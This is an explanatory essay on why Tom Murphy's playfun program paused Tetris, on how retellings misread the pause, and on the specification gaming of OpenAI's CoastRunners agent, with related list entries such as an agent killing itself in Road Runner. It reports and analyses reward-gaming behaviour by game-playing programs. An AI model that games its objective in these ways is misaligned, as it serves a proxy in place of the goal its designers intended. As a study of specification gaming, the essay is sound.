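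This changed as the pile grew. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* explains that the game ends when a new piece has no room to appear, not exactly when the pile reaches the top. When the pile is nearly that high, each piece falls only a row or two before landing, and the next one appears soon afterwards. Murphy noticed "a tiny amount of tetris-like gameplay" at this stage and suggested that some of the futures were now reaching the end of the game.

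It came too late to produce a completed row. Playfun then paused the game, which Murphy called the only clever thing in the run. Under a picture of the nearly full screen he wrote, "Death is imminent, so playfun pauses the game shortly after this". The caption links the pause to the approaching end of the game but does not explain why pausing should have scored better than anything else.

### The pauses in Bubble Bobble

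Murphy gave a fuller explanation for Bubble Bobble, in which two small dinosaurs, Bub and Bob, trap monsters in bubbles. Playfun controlled Bub and did surprisingly well, getting further than Murphy had in his recording. On Bub's last life, playfun began to pause the game when the situation was bad. One pause lasted about a thousand frames, or nearly 17 seconds, after which playfun unpaused the game and quickly killed three monsters.

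Pausing held the monsters still while playfun went on using up its futures at ten frames a round. No future was longer than 800 frames, so by the end of the thousand-frame pause playfun had used up every button press that was in its plans when the pause began. Throughout the pause, it also discarded bad futures and added random presses, and eventually it found a sequence that worked well from the frozen position.

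But playfun could not plan to wait for better futures, because its score did not measure the value of having new ones later. Each ten-frame step of the pause had to outscore the alternatives on its own. Murphy's explanation was that paused states "probably look like modest progress", because values such as the music cursor were still going up. Each step of the pause therefore scored a little, which was enough when the alternatives scored less.

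During development, Murphy had found that the motif in which no buttons are pressed sometimes gained so much weight that it filled every future, and playfun just waited. He blamed the game's clocks (frame counters and the music cursor), which usually made waiting look like an improvement. He limited the motif weights and reserved a few futures for motifs chosen regardless of weight. These changes stopped waiting from taking over completely, but the clocks remained in the objective.

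Pausing seems to have helped Bub partly by luck. *Learnfun & Playfun* (Tom 7, 2013), Murphy's August 2013 instructions for a later release of the programs, calls the start button an annoyance in most games. Murphy, who also publishes as Tom 7, acknowledged that pausing sometimes let playfun wait when all its futures were bad, but added that if playfun pauses a lot, "it probably has no idea what it's doing, anyway".

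### How a pause could win in Tetris

Murphy did not apply the Bubble Bobble explanation to Tetris himself, so doing so is an inference. The following example uses only invented numbers to show how it would work. Playfun is about to lose and has only three candidate steps and four futures. Each entry is the weight of the orderings that rise minus the weight of those that fall. Clocks are worth 3 points while the game is running or paused, and a game over resets so much memory that the result is −6.

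| Candidate step | A: press nothing | B: move left | C: drop the piece, then end | D: press start | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press nothing | −6 | −6 | +4 | +3 | 7 |
| Drop the piece | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Press start | +3 | +3 | +3 | −6 | 9 |
| Total for the future | −9 | −9 | +1 | −9 | |

If playfun presses nothing, futures A and B continue until the game is lost. Future C drops the piece for an extra point and is short enough to end before the next piece can appear, so it scores 4. Future D pauses before the game is lost and earns the 3 points from the clocks. If playfun drops the piece immediately, the game is lost in every future, including D, which presses start too late.

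If playfun presses start now, the game pauses and ignores the button presses in futures A, B and C, and each of those futures earns 3 points from the clocks. Future D presses start again, which unpauses the game and leads to a loss. Pausing scores 9 points in total, compared with 7 for the alternative.

The size of the loss does not affect this choice. If a game over subtracted 600 points instead of 6, the optimistic scores would still be 7, 0 and 9. The bottom row, which determines which futures playfun replaces, would change a great deal. In this example C has the best total, so A, B and D are at risk of being replaced.

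The clocks affect the choice. If they stopped whenever the game was paused, the bottom candidate would earn no points. Pressing no buttons would still earn 4 points through future C, so playfun would keep playing.

The same figures explain why the game stays paused. In the next round, pressing start would unpause it, so the first and third rows swap scores. Pressing nothing now scores 9 and pressing start scores 7. Playfun compares its options again every ten frames, and the pause lasts as long as staying paused scores highest.

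The scoring also explains why playfun didn't pause as soon as the game began. Suppose 36 of the 40 futures contain no press of start, and ignore the other four. A paused game earns 3 points in each of the 36, or 108 in total. A game in progress earns 5 points in each future it survives, because new pieces bring points as well as time. Playing on therefore scores 180 if the game survives all 36 futures and 110 if it survives 22, both more than pausing. If it survives only 21, playing on scores 105, so playfun pauses.

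In this version, playfun pauses while more than half of its futures still avoid a game over. Pausing only has to score higher than the remaining futures, so playfun can pause without determining that the game is lost.

The search for new futures eventually succeeded in Bubble Bobble, but it may not be able to save a Tetris game that is one piece from the end. Data Crystal's list shows that the game chooses the next piece in advance and keeps it in memory, so once the current piece has landed, different button presses cannot make room for the next one. If the current piece was still falling, there might have been a good move, but Murphy did not report whether there was one.

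Playfun could also revise its earlier moves through a procedure called backtracking. From time to time it went back, typically several hundred frames, and tried to replace every button press since then. It kept a replacement only if both the route and the final position scored better under the orderings. In Tetris this probably came too late, because the pile had been growing badly for much longer than several hundred frames. Once the pause had lasted longer than the distance playfun went back, everything it tried to replace would have been part of the pause.

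### How strong the inference is

Good evidence supports most of this explanation. Pressing start was among playfun's motifs in Tetris, as in Bubble Bobble, and playfun used the same scoring method in both games. Murphy published a graph of the orderings that learnfun found for Tetris, and some appeared to be frame counters, which rose smoothly throughout the recording. The objective therefore seems to have included clocks. The timing of the pause fits the rest of the account.

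The available evidence doesn't show whether those clocks kept running while the game was paused. Data Crystal lists a frame counter and 80 bytes related to music, and its notes on the code describe a sound routine that appears to run on every frame. Neither the list nor the notes show which values change during a pause. A game can keep running its sound routine without advancing the music, and it can be written to stop its frame counter during a pause.

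If none of the values in the objective rose during the pause, the Bubble Bobble explanation would not apply to Tetris. The program could then have selected the pause only if every other step also scored zero and playfun happened to break the tie in favor of pausing. Murphy's report covers a single run, so such a coincidence is hard to rule out, though it would be remarkable at exactly that moment.

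Anyone with the game and an emulator could settle the question about the clocks. Learnfun saves its orderings to a file, so an experimenter could pause Tetris near the end of a game, leave it paused for a few hundred frames, and check which orderings rise. This is much easier than finding out what the boat's agent had learned, because playfun's objective is a list of memory locations with weights, with no neural network to interpret.

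A new run could test the rest. Tom 7 described how to edit a recording so that start appears only on a single frame at the beginning, and left users to decide whether that was cheating. A later version of the programs on GitHub lets users skip the menus, but its instructions describe this as cheating because the programs then never learn the menus. Without start among its motifs, playfun could pause only by replacing a recorded press of select with start. But a game that ended normally under those conditions would show only that playfun needs the start button to pause.

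A more informative test would keep the start button available and remove every ordering that rises during a pause. If playfun then played until the game was over, the clocks probably caused the original pause. If it still paused just before the last piece, the explanation that works for Bubble Bobble would be wrong for Tetris.

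## Who said that the only winning move is not to play?

The sentence comes from *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game about nuclear war. Thirty years later, Murphy quoted it to end his account of Tetris. Playfun did not produce the line itself, since the program's only output was a file of button presses for an emulator to play back.

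### From the film to the Tetris paper

The computer in the film, which its inventor calls Joshua, comes close to launching real missiles. To stop it, the characters make it play tic-tac-toe against itself, and game after game ends in a draw. Joshua then simulates one nuclear war after another, finds no winner in any of them, and abandons the launch. It calls nuclear war a strange game and says that the only winning move is not to play.

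Murphy wrote "Truly, the only winning move is not to play" directly after reporting that playfun had paused Tetris and left it paused. He didn't name the film or attribute the thought to the program. He had opened the paragraph with another joke, saying he chose Nintendo's version of Tetris "as a tribute to litigation" because Nintendo had tried to sue a rival version out of existence. He joked about other games too, ending a caption with "Mario, Touché" when Mario followed a hard-won success by jumping into a pit.

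The line can be mistaken for an explanation of the event because Joshua and playfun both simulated what might happen next and stopped playing when the results were bad. But Joshua also checked who had won each war and stated what all the wars had in common, and Murphy described nothing in playfun that did either.

Many people probably learned the story from Murphy's 16-minute video and never read the paper. Hackaday's *Teaching a computer to play Mario seemingly through voodoo* (2013) advised readers to watch the video first, and Murphy called it the more fun way to learn about his results. Comments in *NES-game playing AI*, a LessWrong discussion thread, suggest that the video ends with the Tetris pause. One commenter noted that the video omits the Bubble Bobble pauses described in the paper. Viewers who skipped the paper missed that passage, which best explains why a pause might score well.

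Some commenters under the Hackaday post attributed attitudes to the program that Murphy had not reported. Several quoted the film, and one wrote "Hello Joshua". Another compared the program to "a kid that refuses defeat". These are nearly opposite readings of the pause, since Joshua accepts that it can't win, while the child won't accept that it has lost.

### Four things playfun would have had to do

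If the line from the film described playfun's reasoning, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Playfun foresaw the end of the game.
2. It represented that end as a loss.
3. It worked out that pausing would prevent the loss.
4. It concluded that playing Tetris cannot lead to a win.

A writer who says only that the program paused "to avoid losing" needs everything except the conclusion about Tetris in general.

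There is some support for the idea that playfun predicted the end of the game. Murphy thought the end "probably" appeared in some of the futures. This is a good guess, because the longest futures lasted 13 seconds, and a Tetris game with a nearly full screen doesn't last much longer than that unless the player clears rows.

Those simulations gave playfun limited information, however, because it scored only the memory at the end of each future. If the game ended five seconds into a 13-second future, playfun scored only the values left in memory eight seconds later. If the game ended on the last frame, the memory might hardly have changed yet.

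Other games give better evidence that the look-ahead was real. In Pac-Man, playfun steered straight at ghosts that turned away just in time, and it slipped in and out of a tiny gap between two of them. In Hudson's Adventure Island, it aimed at enemies that had not yet appeared on the screen. In Super Mario Bros., Mario was about to hit an enemy from below, which would normally kill him. But he had just started to fall, and the game counts any contact while he is moving downwards as a stomp, so he bounced off the enemy and reached a platform he would otherwise have missed.

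A person would need luck or long practice to play like this, but Playfun had already run each move in the emulator and kept the ones that turned out well. The commenter RobotHero gave this explanation in April 2013, in the MetaFilter thread *A general technique for automating NES games*. So "It saw the end coming" is fair shorthand for what probably happened in Tetris, as long as "saw" means that some simulations ran past the end of the game.

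### A program with no measure of losing

Murphy's method treated rising values as winning but had no definition of losing. He thought a recording of a player dying in the game would help in several ways, but he decided against using one because it would have complicated what the program learned. Nothing therefore marked a game over as bad, and a game over could affect playfun's choices only by changing values that had tended to rise while Murphy was playing.

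If a version of Tetris congratulated the player for completing ten rows and then set every counter in memory back to zero, a player who wanted to win would aim for the tenth row. Playfun would not steer towards that victory, because the reset would make its objectives collapse, just as a game over might. If each game over instead added one to a counter near the front of several of playfun's orderings, playfun would tend to steer towards defeat.

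Murphy's run of The Karate Kid came close to this in practice. The player wins a fight by reducing the opponent's health, but playfun's objectives could only count values that went up. In the final round, playfun brought its own fighter and the opponent to zero health at the same moment. The game treats a tie as a loss for the player, so it returned to the title screen.

Other programs do have objectives that penalize losing. *Goal Misgeneralisation*, a GitHub page that reproduces a list of specification-gaming examples, includes a program based on AlphaGo that a developer named Chew applied to tic-tac-toe in 2019. A loss counted as the negative of a win, and the program, which was allowed to pass, learned to pass forever. If a loss scores −1 and an unfinished game scores 0, never making a move is better than losing. This is much closer to the line from the film than anything in playfun,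 and it involves the same game, tic-tac-toe.

### Would a program that avoided losing jump into a pit?

If playfun had a general aim of staying alive, that aim should show in the other games Murphy tried. But Mario jumped into the first pit of the third level, and Murphy thought this was probably the best future playfun had found. Mario later had some success on the level but, in Murphy's words, "eventually suicides too many times". In its report on the video, The Mary Sue, a website about popular culture, listed "not falling down a bottomless hole" among the goals the program might learn from watching Murphy.

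Murphy called Bub's wasted lives in Bubble Bobble a common theme in games that bring a character back quickly. The character in Adventure Island lost his last life by jumping straight into a vibrating skull surrounded by fireballs.

These deaths don't settle the matter, because losing a life is different from losing the game. A chess player who gives up a knight may still be trying to win. Bub did become careful and start pausing on his last life, and the Adventure Island character became careful once his health was almost gone. Tetris has no spare lives, so a full screen ends the game at once. Someone could argue that playfun avoided game overs even though it didn't avoid losing lives.

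Adventure Island is evidence against this, since that fatal jump did end the game, but one blunder by a weak player proves little. More importantly, avoiding game overs would not show that playfun represented them as losses. A game over may reset far more of the memory than a lost life does, and it stops whatever values were rising, so futures in which the game continued would often score higher on playfun's objectives. That scoring would produce both Bub's caution and his earlier deaths, which lowered the scores very little, whereas an aim of survival would explain only the caution.

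The comparison with Mario is also limited because playfun may have had no way to pause Super Mario Bros., which needs only one press of start to begin. Mario's jump into the pit shows how little a death affected the objectives, but it doesn't show that playfun would not have paused if it could.

### Pausing for thirteen seconds, or for good

Playfun could pause the game without working out that pausing prevents a loss, because it chose what to press by comparing scores. It tried pressing start along with its other candidates, and pressed it for real when that scored highest. If the explanation based on the game's clocks is right, pausing scored highest because some values kept rising while the game was paused.

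Playfun simulated no future longer than about 13 seconds, so a pause that delayed the end of the game by 14 seconds would have produced the same results as one that prevented it for good. The program also committed to only a sixth of a second at a time, so it never had to choose between losing and never losing.

Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating*, from late 2018, gives the reason for the pause as "to prevent itself from ever losing". The word "ever" makes the claim harder to defend. It describes the result accurately only for as long as somebody leaves the emulator running, and it overstates the program's purpose because playfun could not look that far ahead.

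A commenter on Hackaday's post suggested more modestly that the program was refusing to lose points. That is something playfun might have measured, but the optimistic score it used to choose its next step ignored losses, so the program can't have paused to protect points it had already earned.

### Did it discover that Tetris is unwinnable?

Cracked's spring 2022 article goes further than the other retellings. Its writer described the program as "realizing" that players were supposed to stack blocks, and then credited it with noticing that everyone eventually loses at Tetris, however well they play. The line from the film depends on this general conclusion.

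The mathematical point is a real one. The article assumes that the game chooses its pieces at random, and explains that a long enough series of zigzag pieces will defeat any strategy. Two of the seven shapes are zigzags. If all seven are equally likely, the chance that the next *n* pieces are all zigzags is

(2/7)ⁿ.

This is tiny for large *n*, but it is never zero. Divide an endless game into blocks of *n* pieces. The chance that none of the first *m* blocks consists entirely of zigzags is

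(1 − (2/7)ⁿ)ᵐ,

which gets closer and closer to zero as *m* grows. A fatal series is therefore certain to arrive in the end, if the player survives long enough to meet it.

The wait could be very long. The chance of ten zigzags in a row from a given starting point is about 1 in 276,000, and the chance of a hundred in a row is less than 1 in 10⁵⁴. Playfun never looked more than a few pieces ahead. Its game was ending because, in Murphy's judgment, it had stacked its pieces worse than random placement would have, and a competent player given the same pieces could have gone on for much longer. The fact about perfect play, though true of Tetris, is therefore unrelated to this pause.

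The late pause is weaker evidence of a difference between playfun and Joshua than it may seem. Playfun played until the screen was almost full, so it probably hadn't determined at the start that playing was pointless, but Joshua also reaches its conclusion late, after many simulated wars. A second game would be more informative, because if playfun had learned something general about Tetris, it might pause immediately or never start. Murphy reported no second game.

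His description of the program also suggests that it could hardly have learned such a lesson. Learnfun fixed the objectives before play began, and during play playfun changed only its futures and the weights of its motifs. Extra weight on a motif containing start would make playfun press start more often, but it could develop that habit just as easily in a winnable game.

### How the timing of a pause became a motive

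Murphy himself made the pause sound somewhat deliberate when he wrote in his caption that death was imminent, "so playfun pauses the game". That "so" can imply a purpose, but it can also just link a cause to its effect, as in "the temperature fell, so the pond froze".

The usual short version replaces that "so" with "to". In *Goal Misgeneralisation*, the entry for Tetris reads "Algorithm pauses game indefinitely to avoid losing". The entry for a program that Saunders and colleagues trained to play Road Runner in 2017 reads "Agent kills itself to avoid losing". *Specification Gaming Examples*, a fuller copy of the same list, explains that the Road Runner agent died at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. In both entries, "to avoid losing" is best read as a rough description of what the behaviour achieved. It can't mean that both programs wanted to survive, since one got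 its own character killed.

*Specification Gaming Examples* also has an entry for playfun's deaths in Bubble Bobble, in which the program "deliberately dies" to teleport. The list credits the entry to Alex Meiburg and gives Murphy's paper as the original source, but Murphy wrote only that dying "just looks like a fast way of warping to the corner". "Deliberately" is defensible if it means that playfun selected the fatal button presses because of where they led. By that standard, the Tetris pause was deliberate too, but neither entry gives evidence of what, if anything, the program wanted.

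Meiburg is also credited with an entry about ice hockey, from a video that Murphy released in 2014. When playfun was about to lose, it used a bug to make an opposing player disappear, and the game ended in a draw. This and the Tetris pause are weak evidence that playfun usually escapes defeat at the last moment, because people collect such stories for being striking. The list has no entry, for example, for the Adventure Island character's last jump.

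*Goal Misgeneralisation* adds a column for the designer's intended goal, which for Tetris is to play "in a human-like manner". Murphy's paper contradicts this. He wanted playfun to generalize from a person's idea of progress and produce novel play, and he was delighted when it exploited bugs or played more daringly than any person could. A long pause before certain defeat may be poor Tetris, but Murphy never asked the program to imitate people.

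Press accounts also differed on how the program got its definition of winning. The Daily Dot reported that Murphy defines for playfun what it means to win, and that playfun then "knows" this. The Mary Sue said the program learned his goals by watching him. The second version is closer to the truth, because learnfun picked out the values from his recording. Saying that playfun "knows" what it means to win is fair shorthand for its having that list of values, but the program could not recognize a victory.

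A slightly altered version of the film's line also appears on a programming forum. In the thread *AI learns how to play Super Mario World*, EnriqueGonzalez recalled seeing the Tetris story on the YouTube channel Vsauce. He wrote that the program paused when it knew it was going to lose, then wondered in brackets whether "understood" might be a better word, or whether the program had thought rationally about the consequences. He gave "the logic behind that action" as "the best way not to lose, is by no playing".

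The post presents Murphy's joke as the program's reasoning. It also changes the wording from winning to not losing, which suits Tetris better because an endless game has no final victory. The post places the pause "after a few rounds and teaching", but Murphy was reporting playfun's first run on his recording of the game.

EnriqueGonzalez didn't name the video he had seen. Vsauce's *Why Do We Play Games?* has a fitting title but seems too early, because Blazenhoff (2013) shared it on the website Laughing Squid, in a post of the same name, on 25 March, a week before the date on Murphy's paper. The added reasoning may have come from another Vsauce video or from a viewer's memory of one. It was not in the paper, where Murphy, not the program, connects Tetris with *WarGames*.

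## Who built the two programs, and with what methods?

Murphy wrote playfun in his spare time, and OpenAI staff trained the agent that drove the boat. Both original reports make this clear, but retellings get the people, the methods and even the games wrong. Some of these errors are trivial, while others change what the story is evidence for.

### Murphy's spare-time project

The byline on the Tetris paper is "Dr. Tom Murphy VII Ph.D." On his home page, Murphy lists his years as a doctoral student as 2001 to 2007, so he had finished about six years before playfun appeared. His doctoral work was on programming languages for software that runs across several computers, rather than on game-playing programs. Smithsonian magazine's *This Computer Could Soon Beat You At Super Mario Bros* mistakenly introduced him as a PhD student. The mistake is understandable because he had put the paper on a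 web address belonging to Carnegie Mellon University, where he took the degree.

Details in Murphy's paper suggest that he worked on Playfun at home. On the first page, where researchers usually name their university or employer, he assigned the copyright to "the Regents of the Wikiplia Foundation", apparently as a joke. He ran Playfun as one master process and twelve helpers on a six-core processor, and captioned a graph of their activity "Keeps the bedroom warm". He left the program running while he travelled, and began writing the paper on an aeroplane. He stopped the Bubble Bobble run partly because he wanted to see other games before the conference deadline.

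It is less clear who employed Murphy at the time. The biography for his 2013 talk calls him "a professional software-person and whimsical research-hobbyist" and names no company. YouTube's *How Pac Tom spent 16 years running through every street in Pittsburgh*, written after October 2022, describes him as a software engineer at Google but doesn't give the year he started. He may have worked there in April 2013, but the paper doesn't credit any employer with a part in the project. It does mention Google as the maker of a library that playfun's processes used to exchange messages, but anyone could use that library.

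Nor would a job at Google have made playfun a DeepMind program, because in April 2013 Google did not yet own DeepMind.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2013 | Murphy publishes the playfun paper at SIGBOVIK |
| December 2013 | DeepMind publishes its first paper on learning to play Atari games |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| December 2015 | OpenAI's founders announce the new organisation |
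| 21 December 2016 | Clark and Amodei publish the post about the boat |

OpenAI cannot have built playfun, since OpenAI did not exist for another two and a half years. DeepMind was already working in London, so the dates alone don't rule it out, but Murphy's paper does. The table also shows that playfun did not come from DeepMind's Atari work. DeepMind trained a neural network to play from the screen image, and its paper on that work came out eight months after Murphy's.

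### Who trained the boat's agent

Clark and Amodei wrote that "we trained an RL agent" without saying who programmed it, so it is safest to credit the agent to OpenAI and the account of it to Clark and Amodei. DeepMind's article on specification gaming cites them as "Amodei & Clark". Either order is reasonable, because OpenAI's post lists Clark first as an author but Amodei first in its invitation to get in touch.

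The CoastRunners agent was part of an internal experiment at OpenAI, and Clark and Amodei called its behaviour "harmless and amusing" in the context of a video game. The AI Incident Database names the right organisation, but its entry says that OpenAI "developed and deployed an AI system, which harmed OpenAI", and places the problem after deployment. The wording probably comes from the database's format, since a catalogue of AI failures needs to record who deployed a system and who was harmed. But someone who relied on the entry would think that a product had failed in use, when researchers had noticed a problem during their own tests.

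### Did either program use deep learning?

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the numbers in those layers, often millions of them. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. Deep learning did not produce the Tetris pause, because Playfun had no neural network. It used two files derived from the recording, one of weighted memory orderings and one of weighted motifs, and chose its button presses by search.

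The broader term "machine learning" fits. Murphy applied it to his own method when he discussed overfitting, the danger that he had tuned the programs so closely to Super Mario Bros. that they would fail on other games.

Reinforcement learning describes at most a minor part of playfun. The program learned a little by trial and error, because it reweighted motifs during play. Each setback multiplied a motif's weight by 0.8, so three in a row would cut it roughly in half. But Murphy thought this part was "probably not necessary", and playfun still picked every ten-frame step by running simulations and comparing them.

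A commenter in *Wireheading :)*, a LessWrong discussion, made a different distinction, saying that a programmer who has to define a reward counter explicitly is "just doing normal reinforcement-learning". On this view, Murphy's programs would be unusual because nobody had to define one. The distinction is useful, but it concerns where the objective came from, and a program can pursue an inferred objective by either search or reinforcement learning.

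Some early coverage, such as Vice's *This Computer Program Can Teach Itself to Beat Super Mario Bros*, exaggerated how much playfun learned alone. The 2013 version needed a person to play first. Murphy listed self-teaching as something he might try later, with playfun starting with no objectives, pressing buttons at random, finding which bytes it could increase, and building its orderings from the results. Yirka (2013), in *Programmer creates lexicographic ordering code to play early Nintendo games*, was more accurate in contrasting Murphy's approach with programs that learn how people play and then mimic them. Playfun did reuse a person's button presses, but it recombined them to raise its objectives, not to repeat the person's game.

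There is much less information about the boat's program, because Clark and Amodei didn't name the algorithm. Their only mention of neural networks concerns one of their proposed remedies, not the program that steered the boat. They warned that a network used to work out the reward function for a new game might assign high rewards to situations that correspond to no sensible goal.

The post doesn't support the claim that the boat's agent used deep learning, but the claim is probably true. Universe connected agents to games through the pixels on the screen, and by 2016 neural networks were the usual tool for learning from pixels. An older annotation in the AI Incident Database lists "Universe software" under "AI Techniques", which doesn't identify the algorithm the agents used.

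A wrong guess about the algorithm would change little in the boat's story. Because circling scored more points than finishing, any method that was good enough at raising the score could have ended up circling in the lagoon. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one misses, so the agent's ability matters more than whether it contained a neural network.

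The same mistake is more serious for playfun. People who believe a neural network paused Tetris may assume the cause lies in millions of hard-to-interpret numbers. They would have no reason to look for a short list of memory locations, where the cause probably is.

### How DeepMind got into the Tetris story

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a list of specification-gaming examples that she had spent months collecting. Developers and journalists shared it widely that autumn, and the Tetris pause was one of their favorite entries. The Daily Mail ran the story under a headline about a Google DeepMind researcher, referring to Krakovna, who had collected the example but had no part in producing it.

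In the blog post that introduced her list, Krakovna credited the demonstration of the circling boat to OpenAI. According to DeepMind's later article, the collection, by then around 60 examples, drew on existing lists and contributions from other people. One of the article's examples, a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, came from the YouTube channel Code Bullet.

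Kotaku named Murphy in its article about the list. But the article opens with a contest run by OpenAI, introduces Krakovna before Murphy, and ends with DeepMind's work on StarCraft II, so a reader could easily think the Tetris program belonged to one of the two laboratories. The blog post *How AI Agents Cheat* doesn't say who made the "Tetris playing bot". It quotes the example alongside others about neural networks that sorted mushrooms and an AI trained to recognize skin cancer, so readers would naturally picture the same kind of system. Cracked did better, crediting "a programmer" and giving the correct year, but it left out Murphy's name.

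None of these writers states that DeepMind, OpenAI or a neural network paused Tetris. The headline above the story or the examples beside it only imply the wrong credit. Kill Screen's headline *Google's AI has conquered Tetris. Next up?* links Google to the game more explicitly, but it is about a success, and playfun failed to complete a single row. The headline might still have led some people to remember "Google's AI" and Tetris together.

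The neural network may have come from a different game-playing program, MarI/O, which the video maker SethBling made to play Super Mario World. According to a description reproduced in HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on MarI/O*, the program consists of "neural networks and genetic algorithms". Genetic algorithms keep the best of many candidates and vary them to produce the next batch.

People discussed this program and Murphy's in the same places. In June 2015, FlowingData's *Computer program learns to play classic Nintendo games* mentioned Murphy's work after covering another project earlier that week, probably MarI/O, and correctly called his "a different approach". EnriqueGonzalez, the forum user who presented Murphy's joke as the program's logic, told the Tetris story in a thread about an AI learning Super Mario World. Someone writing from memory could easily merge the two programs,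 though there is no evidence that any particular writer did.

The Tetris pause came from a search program that Murphy ran once, on a desktop computer in 2013, with settings he had tuned for another game. Crediting DeepMind makes the pause look like evidence about the most advanced learning systems of 2018. Readers who want to check the experiment also won't find it in DeepMind's publications, though Murphy's paper and code are freely available.

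### Why a high score would not explain the pause

An earlier Kotaku article described playfun's method correctly by quoting Murphy's summary, in which an objective function derived from a recording of a player's inputs guides a search. By 2018 the site was instead claiming that he taught the program with high scores. Points may well explain why the program stacked pieces hastily.

But the score can't easily explain the pause. If the last piece earns 10 points before the game ends, a program that maximizes only points gets 10 by playing on and nothing by pausing, so it should play on and lose. If the last piece earned nothing, the two options would tie. Pausing would beat playing on only if the game took away points for losing, or if something other than points counted as progress.

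One version of the story that circulates online adds a score penalty when the game ends, and a learner set to maximize its Tetris score pauses to avoid it. Murphy reported no such motive, and playfun's rule for choosing its next step ignored losses. In this version, the program also learns normal Tetris technique first, which makes the pause look like a competent player's last resort. Murphy judged the program's stacking to be worse than random.

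Kotaku's description of the method would suit the boat, whose agent did learn from a game's score. For Tetris, nobody chose playfun's measures of success. Learnfun inferred them from Murphy's play and apparently included some clocks along with the score. When writers apply Kotaku's description to Tetris as well, both stories seem to show a designer choosing a bad measure of success.

One remedy that Clark and Amodei proposed for the boat was to imitate human players. Murphy's program, Playfun, also learned from a demonstration rather than from high scores, but it extracted a goal from the recording and pursued it in its own way. Its failure at Tetris therefore doesn't count against imitation, but it does show that a person's play can be a poor guide to the person's goal.

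### Atari, power-ups and the shaping reward

Mistakes about the game itself tend to be less harmful. A Broadview Press case study calls CoastRunners an Atari game, although OpenAI's original post describes a screenshot as showing "a web game interface". The case study explains the scoring and the intended goal correctly, so the mistake does not affect its argument.

The label could mislead a reader who knows the field, because researchers have long used Atari games to compare learning algorithms. A loophole does no harm in those comparisons, as Krakovna and colleagues note, but it did in OpenAI's benchmark, which was meant to measure performance at racing.

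The 2022 paper *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* describes the boat as collecting "powerups", while the post it cites refers to targets. "Powerups" is still a reasonable name, because Amodei told Wiblin that the targets gave the boat turbo.

DeepMind described the points as a shaping reward. A shaping reward normally supplements a reward for the goal itself, so the term suggests that OpenAI rewarded the agent for finishing the race and added a bonus for the green blocks. But Clark and Amodei described only the game's own scoring.

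The two accounts call for different repairs. Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping rewards can change which policy is best "if they are not potential-based". To make a shaping reward potential-based, a designer first attaches a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every situation s. It might measure how far round the course the boat has travelled. Whenever the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives a bonus of

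Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

(The full rule also allows for rewards that count for less the later they arrive.) Moving forward earns a bonus, and moving back costs the same amount. If the boat goes from s₁ to s₂, then to s₃, and then back to s₁, its bonuses add up to

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₃)] = 0.

The boat gains nothing from circling, no matter how many circles it completes, and the reward for finishing determines which policy is best. The targets worked differently. In the invented lagoon game, each circle returned the boat to its starting point with 300 more points.

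Replacing the bonus with a potential-based one, as DeepMind's account might suggest, would work if OpenAI's agent also had a reward for finishing. If the game's score was the whole reward, as Clark and Amodei's description implies, removing the gain from circling would not give the agent a reason to finish. The researchers would still have to supply that goal, as all three of their proposed remedies were meant to do.

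Krakovna and colleagues' term "shaping reward" is partly defensible. OpenAI's researchers chose to train the agent on the score, so in that sense they did reward it for hitting targets. Targets laid along a route also draw a player round the course, much as a shaping reward would. But the original post contradicts the term if it means that OpenAI invented the points for hitting targets.

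## When words of intent are justified for a game-playing program

Murphy and OpenAI's researchers used words of intent before anyone retold their stories. Murphy called the Tetris pause the run's only "cleverness". Elsewhere in his paper, he writes that Mario "gets very nervous" in front of pits and that Pac-Man turns towards ghosts "knowing that they will change direction in time". Murphy was joking, and few readers will take him literally. He also explained how playfun scored its moves, so readers can understand the behaviour without relying on the jokes.

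The wording in OpenAI's post is harder to set aside because the post is serious. Clark and Amodei wrote that an agent may "subvert its environment" and described it as "prioritizing the acquisition of reward signals above other measures of success". Prioritizing means ranking at least two aims, but the post describes no aim for the boat's agent except the score. The other measures of success were the researchers' own. Clark and Amodei also hoped to specify goals that agents could not misinterpret. The agent had raised the score very effectively, so if anyone misread the score, it was the researchers, who took it as a sign of progress in the race.

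Banning all words of intent would rule out wording in the original reports as well as in the retellings. It would also make ordinary description clumsy, since people say a chess program "threatens" a queen without misleading anyone.

### Predicting with beliefs and goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a standard in his article "Intentional Systems" (1971) and developed it in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We take the physical stance when we use the laws of physics to predict, for example, that a dropped stone will fall. We take the design stance when we assume that a thing will work as its maker designed it to, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside. We take the intentional stance when we ask which beliefs and goals a thing ought to have in its position, and expect it to do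 whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true.

A chess computer was one of Dennett's main examples. Its opponent can't work through its code during a game, but can predict its moves by treating it as a player who wants to win and knows the rules. The opponent can expect it to take an undefended queen, for example. Dennett held that having beliefs and goals is just being reliably predictable in this way. On his view, the opponent isn't mistaken about the machine, and examining its circuits wouldn't show otherwise.

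This seems to make beliefs far too easy to attribute, a problem Dennett raised himself with the example of a lectern. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but we already knew that, so talk of belief and desire has gained us nothing. Words of intent are useful when they let us predict something that we could not have predicted as easily without them.

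Dennett's standard also means that the retellings can't be dismissed just because playfun's code doesn't contain the sentence "I am about to lose". In *Brainstorms* (1978), he recalled a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board, even though no part of the program contained anything like the sentence "I should get my queen out early". To judge whether playfun knew it was about to lose, we have to ask what else it would have done if it had known.

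### Names that assume the answer

In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped those parts would have. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be shown. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood something.

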